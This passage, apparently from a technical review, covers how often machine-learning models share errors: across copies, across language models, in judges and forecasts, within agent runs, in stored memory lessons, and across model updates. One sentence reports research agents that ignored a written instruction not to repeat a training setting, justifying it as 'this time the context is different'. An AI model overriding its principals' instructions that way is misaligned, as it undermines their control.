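Jordan found that the copies made nearly independent errors, in a narrow sense. Each image has its own error rate, the share of copies that misclassify it. Given those rates, knowing that a copy got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of copies classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If these results were independent, 21.97% of copies would get both right, and 21.83% did.

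Two copies still get many of the same images wrong, and Jordan's figures allow an estimate of how many. Let e be an image's error rate across copies. If errors are independent in his sense, the variance in the number of errors per copy is the sum of e × (1 − e) over all images. He predicted a standard deviation of 0.145% of the test set, or 14.5 errors, so this sum is about 210. The sum of e is the average number of errors, 558. Subtracting 210 leaves the sum of e², about 348, which is the expected number of images that two randomly chosen copies both get wrong.

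About 62% of one copy's errors recur in another, compared with 5.6% if every image were equally difficult (κ ≈ 0.60). Retraining with a new seed would fix about 210 errors and introduce about 210 others. Copies also learn images in nearly the same order, and both findings suggest that some images are hard for the network design as a whole.

Jordan found exceptions. Copies trained very briefly differed in overall quality, as did copies of a large language model, BERT-large, after some runs of additional training went badly. Copies also differed more on test images that did not resemble the training images. Across networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

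### Different language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models from different companies and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

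More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points.

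Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that avoids the flaw they had identified in error consistency. The measure counts different wrong options as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not only their final choices. The researchers compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. Pairs of models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers did not establish why.

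Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses a better one for three models answering questions about images. When two of the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. After a shuffle that broke the link between the two models' answers to each question, they agreed in only 26% to 27%. A general preference for certain answer letters would have survived the shuffle, so the extra agreement must come from particular questions.

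Some of those questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct. On 134 of the 1,500 image questions, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the answer key. The study treats these questions as candidates for checking, since the models may be right or may share an error. MMLU, the large question collection behind both of Kim's leaderboards, has a similar problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong.

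Errors in the answer key could make accurate models look more alike even if their real errors were unrelated. Suppose 67 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models each pick a wrong option at random when they miss a question. If each model's true accuracy is 60%, they will give the same answer on 38% of the questions marked wrong for both. If it is 90%, they will give the same answer on 80% of them, because both models actually answered most of those questions correctly.

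It is unclear how much of Kim's trend this explains. He and his colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task with no such answer key. But they treated human ratings as the truth, and they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The evidence that models share errors is strong, but whether the overlap grows with accuracy needs testing on questions whose answers people have carefully checked.

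### Why estimates of overlap differ

Tan and colleagues reported that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This seems to contradict Kim's 60%. They concluded that such errors are often specific to one model.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Kim and colleagues left out every question that either model got right. Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, probably many of them, since Llama has five times as many weights as the Qwen model. They also required Llama to repeat the error in every sample, while Kim and colleagues compared one answer from each model.

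Both figures could describe the same pair of models. Suppose Llama is wrong on 40% of the questions that Qwen consistently gets wrong. It gives Qwen's wrong answer on 60% of those shared errors, and on 40% of these matching answers it does so every time. The overlap by Tan's measure is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%, even though the two models agree on 60% of their joint errors.

The answer format also matters. Kim's models chose from a short list, whereas Tan's wrote their own answers and had many more ways to be wrong. Coincidental agreement is much less likely in free text, so even a 9.6% overlap suggests some common cause. Several models have also made up the same names for software packages that do not exist.

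| Study | Errors counted | What the other model must do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Questions both models get wrong | Choose the same wrong option | 60% |
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors | Give the same wrong answer every time | 9.6% |
| Jordan, derived | All of one copy's errors | Misclassify the same image in any way | about 62% |

If a user has received a wrong answer and is deciding whether to ask another model, Kim's figure overstates the chance that the second model will repeat the error, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. Tan's figure understates that chance, because it excludes cases where the second model gives the same wrong answer on most tries but not all. Tan's figure also comes from a single pair of models, the second much larger than the first.

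### Consensus among different models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

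Whether voting helps depends on what it is compared with. The study concludes that it does not help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which averaged about 75%. The best model is a better choice than the vote for someone who already knows which model that is, but the vote may be better for someone who doesn't. The hardest questions were hard for different reasons. Some required a document that the models did not have, some depended on a court ruling made after their training, and one contained a mistake. On others, the models overlooked answers such as "none of the above" and chose a more specific option.

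Whether a vote among models picks the right answer depends heavily on how scattered the wrong answers are. If three of seven models are right, the correct answer wins when the other four all give different answers and loses when those four agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes this with a shared-misconception rate, the probability that a mistaken model gives the wrong answer that other mistaken models tend to give. When every model gives the same wrong answer, no method that relies only on their agreement can detect the error.

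Companies also use language models to judge other models' answers, and shared errors can bias these judgments. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Using judges from several companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

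### Forecasts and shared luck

Predictions about future events pose a further problem because their outcomes depend partly on chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs, and he concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

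Forecasters' errors can correlate this strongly even when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose two people forecast many tosses of a fair coin, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The coin contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's errors, and the variation in that person's forecasts contributes 0.01. Both people face the same tosses, so they share only the coin's part, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.96.

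Spiro's data gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The Metaculus community had a Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast) of 0.084, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If all of the community's error were bad luck that the models shared, and the rest of the models' errors were unrelated, the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The effect of shared outcomes could be smaller, because the community probably made some avoidable errors, or larger, because the models received only the question and some background and may have lacked information that the community had.

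A better test is how much averaging the forecasts would help. For any question, whatever its outcome,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

The last term does not depend on the outcome, so luck cannot inflate it. Spiro's published scores, average errors and correlations imply that two of his models typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (root mean square) on the same question. By this formula, the average of all three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the 0.161 of Claude, the best single model. Consulting all three would therefore have been useful despite the correlation of 0.77.

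All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for people, but those figures may not come from comparable questions. Human experts' errors can also be substantially correlated. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) shows that professional forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate euro area growth together. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) report in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that most of the benefit of averaging economists' forecasts comes from the first five to ten.

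Correlations between the errors of models and those of prediction markets look much lower, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 for the ten models in *TimeSeek* (2026). But that study compared the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction, so its results do not show that Spiro's models were unusually alike.

More recent forecasts give stronger evidence that models forecast alike. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' probabilities for 104 soccer matches and found an average correlation of 0.943. The correlation is between the forecasts themselves, so shared luck doesn't affect it, although models also agree when they all correctly recognize the stronger team. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047, or about 1%.

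*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that the strongest general-purpose models made very similar predictions. For a fixed number of forecasts, the best mix always included more than one model. Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace, even though it ranked third in accuracy on its own, because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

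## Repeating a mistake within a task and from one task to the next

In a longer task, everything the model writes stays in its context and can affect what it writes next, whereas 15 answers sampled separately to the same question cannot influence each other. This matters especially for agents, which are programs that run a language model in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a web search or a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. Seeing an earlier error might help a model avoid a second one. It might also make a second one more likely, because language models learn in pretraining to continue a text the way it has gone so far.

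### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task whose steps are each very easy. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote the new total. The task required no outside knowledge and no plan from the model.

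All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half of runs would have no errors after 68 turns, since 0.99^68 ≈ 0.5. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

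The decline could have come from the growing context or from the errors in it. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with no errors in the history, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They called this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors.

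Larger models were more accurate over long tasks but no better at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion weights each (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they also got worse as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers suggest this is because larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one.

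Reasoning before answering removed the effect. When some Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had extra training that rewarded them for completing tasks, which may have weakened their tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The program also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned about each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. When ordinary models were told to show their work, their accuracy still fell as the planted errors increased.

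How much self-conditioning matters in realistic tasks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning. Their criteria were loose and included overlong plans and misjudged progress, so these shares are only a rough guide.

### Correction with and without outside help

To help models catch their own errors, Sinha and colleagues told them to recheck the total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. A program that kept only the most recent turns in the context, and so left fewer old errors there, did help models without reasoning. This works only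 when a task does not depend on older material.

Outside information can be much more effective. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's own counts in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval also put the true count in front of every later message, and the model returned to the right number within one or two steps each time.

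After the change, the model had correctly added one to the last number at every step. It could have found the error only by looking further back, and nothing prompted it to do so. Serval's reminder, however, supplied the right answer. An agent usually gets less help, such as an error message when an action fails.

### Repeating a failed action

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether such error messages make a model less likely to repeat the failed action. The actions were tool calls, which are short commands for software such as a calendar or an address book. Most agent programs respond to a failed call by adding both the call and the error message to the context. Gumaan measured the effect as the corrective gain:

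corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the failure)

P is the probability that the model writes exactly that call. A positive gain means the record of the failure made a repeat less likely, and a negative gain means it made one more likely.

The gain was negative in all six models tested. It averaged −17.4 in natural logarithms, or about −1.03 per token, so the record of the failure multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Any exact string starts with a tiny probability, so Gumaan also compared four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When the models always took the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before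 it.

Recording a failure does two things: it puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that did not say whether the call had worked. This splits the change into two terms:

copying term = log P(failed call, after the call and a neutral reply) − log P(failed call, before the attempt)

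meaning term = log P(failed call, after the call and the error message) − log P(failed call, after the call and a neutral reply)

The two terms add up to the negative of the corrective gain. On average, the copying term was 14.5 and the meaning term 2.8, so copying accounted for 83% of the effect. A useful error message should make the meaning term negative. Here it was slightly positive, perhaps because the messages again named the tool and the faulty part of the call. In a second experiment, in which models repaired short programs, the error messages slightly lowered the chance of a repeat, but copying raised it far more.

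These models are very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Kimi K2 has about 600 times as many as the largest. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. The failed call's share rose to 0.88 in the smallest model but only to 0.25 in a Llama model with 1.2 billion weights, which never reproduced the call exactly. A straight line through the six results would reach zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 billion to 79 billion. Gumaan therefore makes no prediction about larger models.

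### Why deleting a failed attempt can backfire

If copying causes the repeats, removing the failed call from the context should help. Gumaan tried several ways of removing it with one model of about 500 million weights, which worked freely on 24 office tasks of up to six steps each.

| What happened after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
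|---|---|---|---|
| The program kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
| It also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
| It deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |
| It replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| It kept the call but blocked exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |

Deleting the attempt made repetition much worse because it restored the exact context that had produced the error. The model in this test always chose the most likely token, so the same context led to the same call. With random sampling, the model would have drawn a new sample after each deletion, as in majority voting, and the result might have been different.

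Replacing a failed call with a description such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted" means the model has no failed call to copy. Across all six models, descriptions like this removed 76% of the increase in the log probability of a repeat. In the 24 tasks, the reduction from 31% to 16% could still be due to chance. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well in the probability tests, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error.

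This does not contradict Sinha's finding that trimming the history helps. In the running-total task, every turn brings a new word, so trimming never returns the model to the situation where it made the mistake. But an agent that deletes a failed call faces the same problem again with the same information.

Repeating fewer calls did not lead the model to solve more tasks. When the program blocked exact repeats, the model sometimes wrote the same wrong call with a piece of the error message attached. It solved more tasks only when the program told it not to repeat failed calls, and that instruction did not clearly reduce repetition. The gain was four tasks, and Gumaan could not explain it. A related study, *MemArbiter* (2026), found that agents repeated fewer actions when the program changed which memories it showed them after a failure, but the study reports only an association.

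### Recovery in larger agents

Larger agents often correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Recovery typically took two steps.

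The study also examined errors that agents made after recovering from an earlier error in the same run. Pairing each recovered error with every later error in its run gave 613 pairs. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall. They recovered from 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and from 47.5% when the types differed. Duan and colleagues conclude that experience with one error helps an agent recover from similar ones.

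That would be the opposite of self-conditioning, but the same pattern could arise without any learning, because some types of error are easier to fix than others. Suppose agents recover from 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, however much experience they have, and the two kinds are equally common. They would recover from 55% of errors overall. But if an agent has already recovered from one type of error, that type is probably easy, so the agent's chance of recovering from another error of the same type is about 77%. Both figures are close to those in the study.

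The speed of recovery gives some further support for learning, though it is also ambiguous. When the agent recovered from both errors in a pair, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. These figures include ties, and similar errors may often take the same number of steps to fix.

The agents may have learned to recover from the error, but they had not learned to avoid it. In 200 of the 613 pairs, an agent fixed a mistake and then made another of the same type within the same run. In the terms used for the driverless cars and the buses, the agents repeated the kind of mistake.

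Repetition also occurs in agents built on 2026 models. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In some games, a legal move that looks like progress can make the level impossible to finish, and the game gives no warning. The strongest agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, completed 91.7% of the sets of levels. When agents reached a dead end, they mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. If the researchers told them the position was lost, they restarted, but most then played into another dead end.

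Most agents reached another dead end whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt. Telling them the rules improved their knowledge of the rules far more than their results. The researchers attribute this to a habit of judging a move by the progress agents can see and neglecting the options it leaves open, and a note about the last failure does not change that habit.

The person who played the same games for comparison also got stuck often. In one game, 52 of this player's 69 attempts at a level ended in a dead end, compared with 173 of 439 attempts by agents, though the figures may cover different mixes of levels. But the player finished every set of levels, which no agent did. So a person can also repeat a failure several times, and the greater difference from networks may lie in what happens over many attempts.

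### Notes that last from one task to the next

An agent's context normally disappears when a task ends, and its weights stay the same unless its developers retrain it on its failures. To carry experience over, many agent programs store notes outside the model. After a task, the program saves a record of the agent's actions and their results, and often has a language model write a short lesson from it. The program then adds relevant notes to the context of later tasks, as a chatbot's memory feature does.

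Such notes can improve an agent's performance. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested an agent on eight sets of tasks, including customer service and household chores in a simulated home. Its average score was 79.5 without notes, 87.0 with lessons from earlier tasks, and 90.2 when it could also open the record behind each lesson and check it.

An average can hide tasks that an agent solves without notes but fails with them. Lee and colleagues studied 355 such failures, all on tasks that the agent had solved in three out of three attempts without notes. Another language model judged the cause of each failure and traced 52% of them to a note that the agent had followed. Most often the note was wrong. In one case, the agent failed after following a lesson that a task was complete once an object stood next to a lit lamp, although the record the lesson was based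 on contradicted this. In other cases, the note was valid but did not apply to the task, or the agent misused it.

The judge found no link to the notes in the other 48%. Agents also vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated the tests without any notes, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before. The figure was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with lessons linked to their records. In this study, good notes made the agent more reliable, even though individual notes misled it.

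Agents that write software also follow notes too readily. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that an agent always solved without notes. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failed attempts in which a note had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agents tended to treat an old solution as the answer instead of checking whether it suited the current task.

When an agent follows an old note and fails, the note may not be the cause. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent controlling a robot failed 93 of 510 test runs and reused positions stored in its memory in 41 of those failures. On a nut-tightening task, it reused stored positions in all six failures but also in all 14 successes, so the same stored recipe worked in some runs and not in others.

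Agents can also ignore a correct note. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that ran machine-learning experiments on their own. One system had a written instruction not to train for 100 epochs again, because this had led to overfitting, but it tested that setting and failed at least six times. The agents justified such repeats by claiming that "this time the context is different." *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analyzed 400 failures of GPT-5.4-mini in a simulated home. In three of the four task groups, the most common errors involved acting against earlier evidence, for example by disregarding a correction the agent had learned. In the fourth group, which concerned failed interactions, the agent did not always find a better action when it avoided the one that had failed.

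### How a faulty lesson can come back

Deleting a wrong lesson may not get rid of it. Suppose an agent has stored the mistaken rule about the lamp. In later tasks it stops as soon as the object is next to the lamp, and the program saves records of those runs. If someone then deletes the rule, the records still include several runs that end at the lamp, and a language model that later draws lessons from them may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

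To limit it, they designed a memory that stores the records but not the lessons. For each new task, the program retrieves relevant records and either shows them as they are or has a model write temporary guidance, which it then discards. They compared this with memories that stored records, lessons or both. Three models worked on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. After the agents had practised for ten rounds, the researchers tested them on new tasks. The table gives the percentage solved, both averaged over all nine combinations of model and test and for three of those combinations individually.

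| What the memory stored | Average of nine | Llama, science | Qwen, household | Gemma, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 | 9.4 | 70.4 | 44.2 |
| Records | 53.5 | 20.0 | 84.4 | 51.7 |
| Lessons | 49.0 | 18.9 | 84.7 | 46.7 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3 | 7.2 | 81.9 | 56.3 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9 | 30.6 | 96.0 | 54.1 |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, despite the paper's title. Stored lessons helped less than stored records, and storing both helped less than storing records alone. But the results varied by model. On the science tasks, Gemma did best with both, while Llama did worse with both than with no memory.

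A more direct comparison gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues had the program write guidance for each task, and either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four combinations they tried. The difference was large for Llama on household tasks (54.7% against 26.7%) but small for Qwen (96.0% against 92.7%).

These results show that storing lessons can do harm, but not that faulty lessons lead to new faulty ones. A stored lesson could lower success just because the agent keeps following it. To look for new faulty lessons arising from old ones, the researchers marked a lesson as suspect if agents that received it succeeded less often than agents that did not. They then traced which older lessons had been in the context when the agent produced the records behind each new one. In most of the six combinations they checked, new lessons were more often suspect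 if they traced back to a suspect lesson, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could also produce this pattern, because if a program retrieves certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, those lessons and the new ones that trace back to them will look suspect even if they are sound. The researchers did not report how many lessons were in each group, and they describe the result as only an association.

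They also tested the immediate effect of a lesson's content. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen solved 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Correct lessons helped much more than wrong ones hurt, since the drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. Checking lessons before storing them also helped in the shopping tasks, where success with a lesson-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson.

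### Whether failures recur despite the lessons

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, followed an agent through 500 financial calculations. After each task, a language model compared the agent's answer with the correct one, diagnosed any error and updated a file of lessons that the agent read before the next task. The agent failed 142 tasks. According to the researchers, 115 of these failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, which suggests that the lessons often did not prevent similar mistakes.

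That figure depends heavily on what counts as a resemblance. The researchers converted each written diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted two failures as related if the similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. They did not report how often two unrelated failures would pass this threshold. All the diagnoses concerned the same type of financial problem, so they may have shared much of their vocabulary even when the causes were different. The method could also miss a repeat if the model described the same cause in different words.

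A low rate of accidental matches would be enough to produce the headline figure. The 142 failures form about 10,000 possible pairs. If 3.7% of those pairs passed the threshold by chance, spread evenly, we would expect about 115 failures to match at least one later failure. The study's other counts are harder to explain this way. Seventeen failures each matched at least 20 later ones, which would almost never happen if accidental matches were spread evenly. So some of the diagnoses do form clusters, but passing the threshold doesn't show whether the members of a cluster share a cause or just a way of describing errors.

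There is also no matching run without lessons, so the 115 failures do not show whether the lessons reduced repetition. Final accuracy on these calculations did rise, from 70.0% to 80.5%, when the program could revise, merge and delete lessons as well as add them, and could consult confirmed earlier failures when diagnosing a new one.

A file of lessons meant to prevent repeated mistakes can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy if it only grows. On another task, labeling numbers in financial documents, Nguyen and colleagues let a program add lessons but never change or remove them. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the file contained 919 entries, accuracy had fallen to 6.85%, and most of the agent's responses contained no usable final answer.

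*ProbeAgent* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether an agent repeats a kind of mistake. After a failure, a program records a suspected cause, such as forgetting to save a file, and builds new tasks in which the same error could occur but other details differ. It then runs the same agent on them. The method classes the error as a habit if the agent forgets to save again in a large enough share of the new tasks, and as specific to the original task if it never does. A wrong calculation in one of the new tasks does not count as a repeat, even if its description sounds similar.

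## What happens to old mistakes when a system is updated

Developers can deal with errors more thoroughly by releasing a new version of a model with different weights than by storing notes outside it, which leaves the weights unchanged. They usually judge the new version by its average accuracy, but this does not show which old mistakes remain or which new ones have appeared.

### Four outcomes

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its replacement answers 850. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

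| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 stay right | 40 newly wrong | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 fixed | 110 wrong again | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. This update fixed 90 errors and introduced 40 negative flips, so the new version answers 50 more questions correctly. The score would be the same if the update had fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 190 and introduced 140.

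Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, divided the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, which gives 4% here. A 2026 study by Sheng and Lu divided it by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 5%. The two rates differ much more when the old model is weak. If the old model had answered 100 questions correctly and the new one got 40 of those wrong, the rate would be 4% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

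In the example, 110 of the 200 old errors recur, or 55%. Neither rate measures this share, and studies of updates rarely report it, but it can be calculated from figures they do publish by subtracting the negative flip rate (as a share of all questions) from the new error rate and dividing the result by the old error rate. An error counts as recurring if the new model is wrong again on the same input, even if its wrong answer is different.

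### Flip rates in image and language models

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured several kinds of update to image classifiers on ImageNet photographs. The shares of fixed and recurring errors in the table are calculated from the paper's error and flip rates. All columns except the last are percentages of the test photographs.

| Update | Old errors | New errors | Fixed | Newly wrong | Old errors that recurred |
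|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 79% |
| Larger network (ResNet-50) | 30.2 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 69% |
| Larger network (DenseNet-161) | 30.2 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 62% |
| Twice as many training photographs | 28.6 | 23.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Twice as many categories to tell apart | 19.3 | 23.7 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 81% |

Most old errors remained after every update, including the one that doubled the training data. In the last row, the new network did worse on the original 500 categories because it had another 500 to confuse them with.

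Some images are hard for many networks, so an update corrects fewer old errors but also introduces fewer new ones. If the errors of the old network and ResNet-50 had been unrelated, only 26% of the old errors would have recurred, but about 18% of all images would have become newly wrong, instead of the actual 4.9%.

Language models behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) studied updates to BERT, an early language model, on several classification tasks. On one task, deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, while 2.8% of the answers went from right to wrong. By the same calculation as before, about 66% of the old errors recurred. Since the only possible answers were yes and no, each repeated error was the same wrong answer.

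*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) examines updates to language models that other companies build products on. Such a company trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for its own task, and has to retrain it when the underlying model changes. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 33.1%, but the new version failed more than a third of the problems the old one had solved, or 8.5% of all the problems.

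Echterhoff and colleagues also reported flip rates above 60% for some updates when the task was summarizing conversations. They counted any drop in a word-overlap score as a flip, but a summary can lose a little overlap with the reference text without becoming wrong.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers five updates to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between late 2023 and spring 2025. All five updates raised average accuracy across the tests. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause any changes in their answers between versions.

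The share of previously correct answers that became wrong after an update ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. At the low end, Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. At the high end, version 0.3 of a Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 competition problems that version 0.2 had solved, although its overall score on that set rose by 1.8 percentage points.

Lucky guesses inflate some of these rates, as they did in Li's tests of checkpoints. On GPQA, a four-option science test, 29% to 47% of the right answers became wrong, but the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Luck cannot explain much of the loss on competition problems.

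### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If a company could predict negative flips, it could send the affected questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested how well several warning signs separated these flips from answers that stayed right. They used the same score as Tan's tests of error detectors, on which guessing gets 0.5.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, flips were largely questions the old model barely got right. The old model's low confidence predicted them with a score of 0.74 to 0.84. On one set of programming problems the score was only 0.44 to 0.64, so the new version also failed on problems that the old one had solved with confidence.

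The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and the easier mathematics set. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new versions gave the new answer often helped. A program can have a high probability at every token and still fail because of one wrong line. The best sign also varied between updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

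The scores also depended on knowing which old answers were right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among formerly right answers but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all answers. This is probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses right answers that only the new model would have given. Accuracy clearly rose in one of the three cases they tested, by 1.8 percentage points. But that case had only 17 flips, the method caught five of them, and the researchers had chosen the warning sign after seeing the results. The company would also have to keep both models running.

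### Training a new version to avoid new errors

Developers can instead reduce flips during training. Distillation trains one model partly to imitate another's outputs, and here the new version imitates the old. Yan and colleagues used a form called focal distillation:

total loss = usual loss + weight × distance between the old and new outputs

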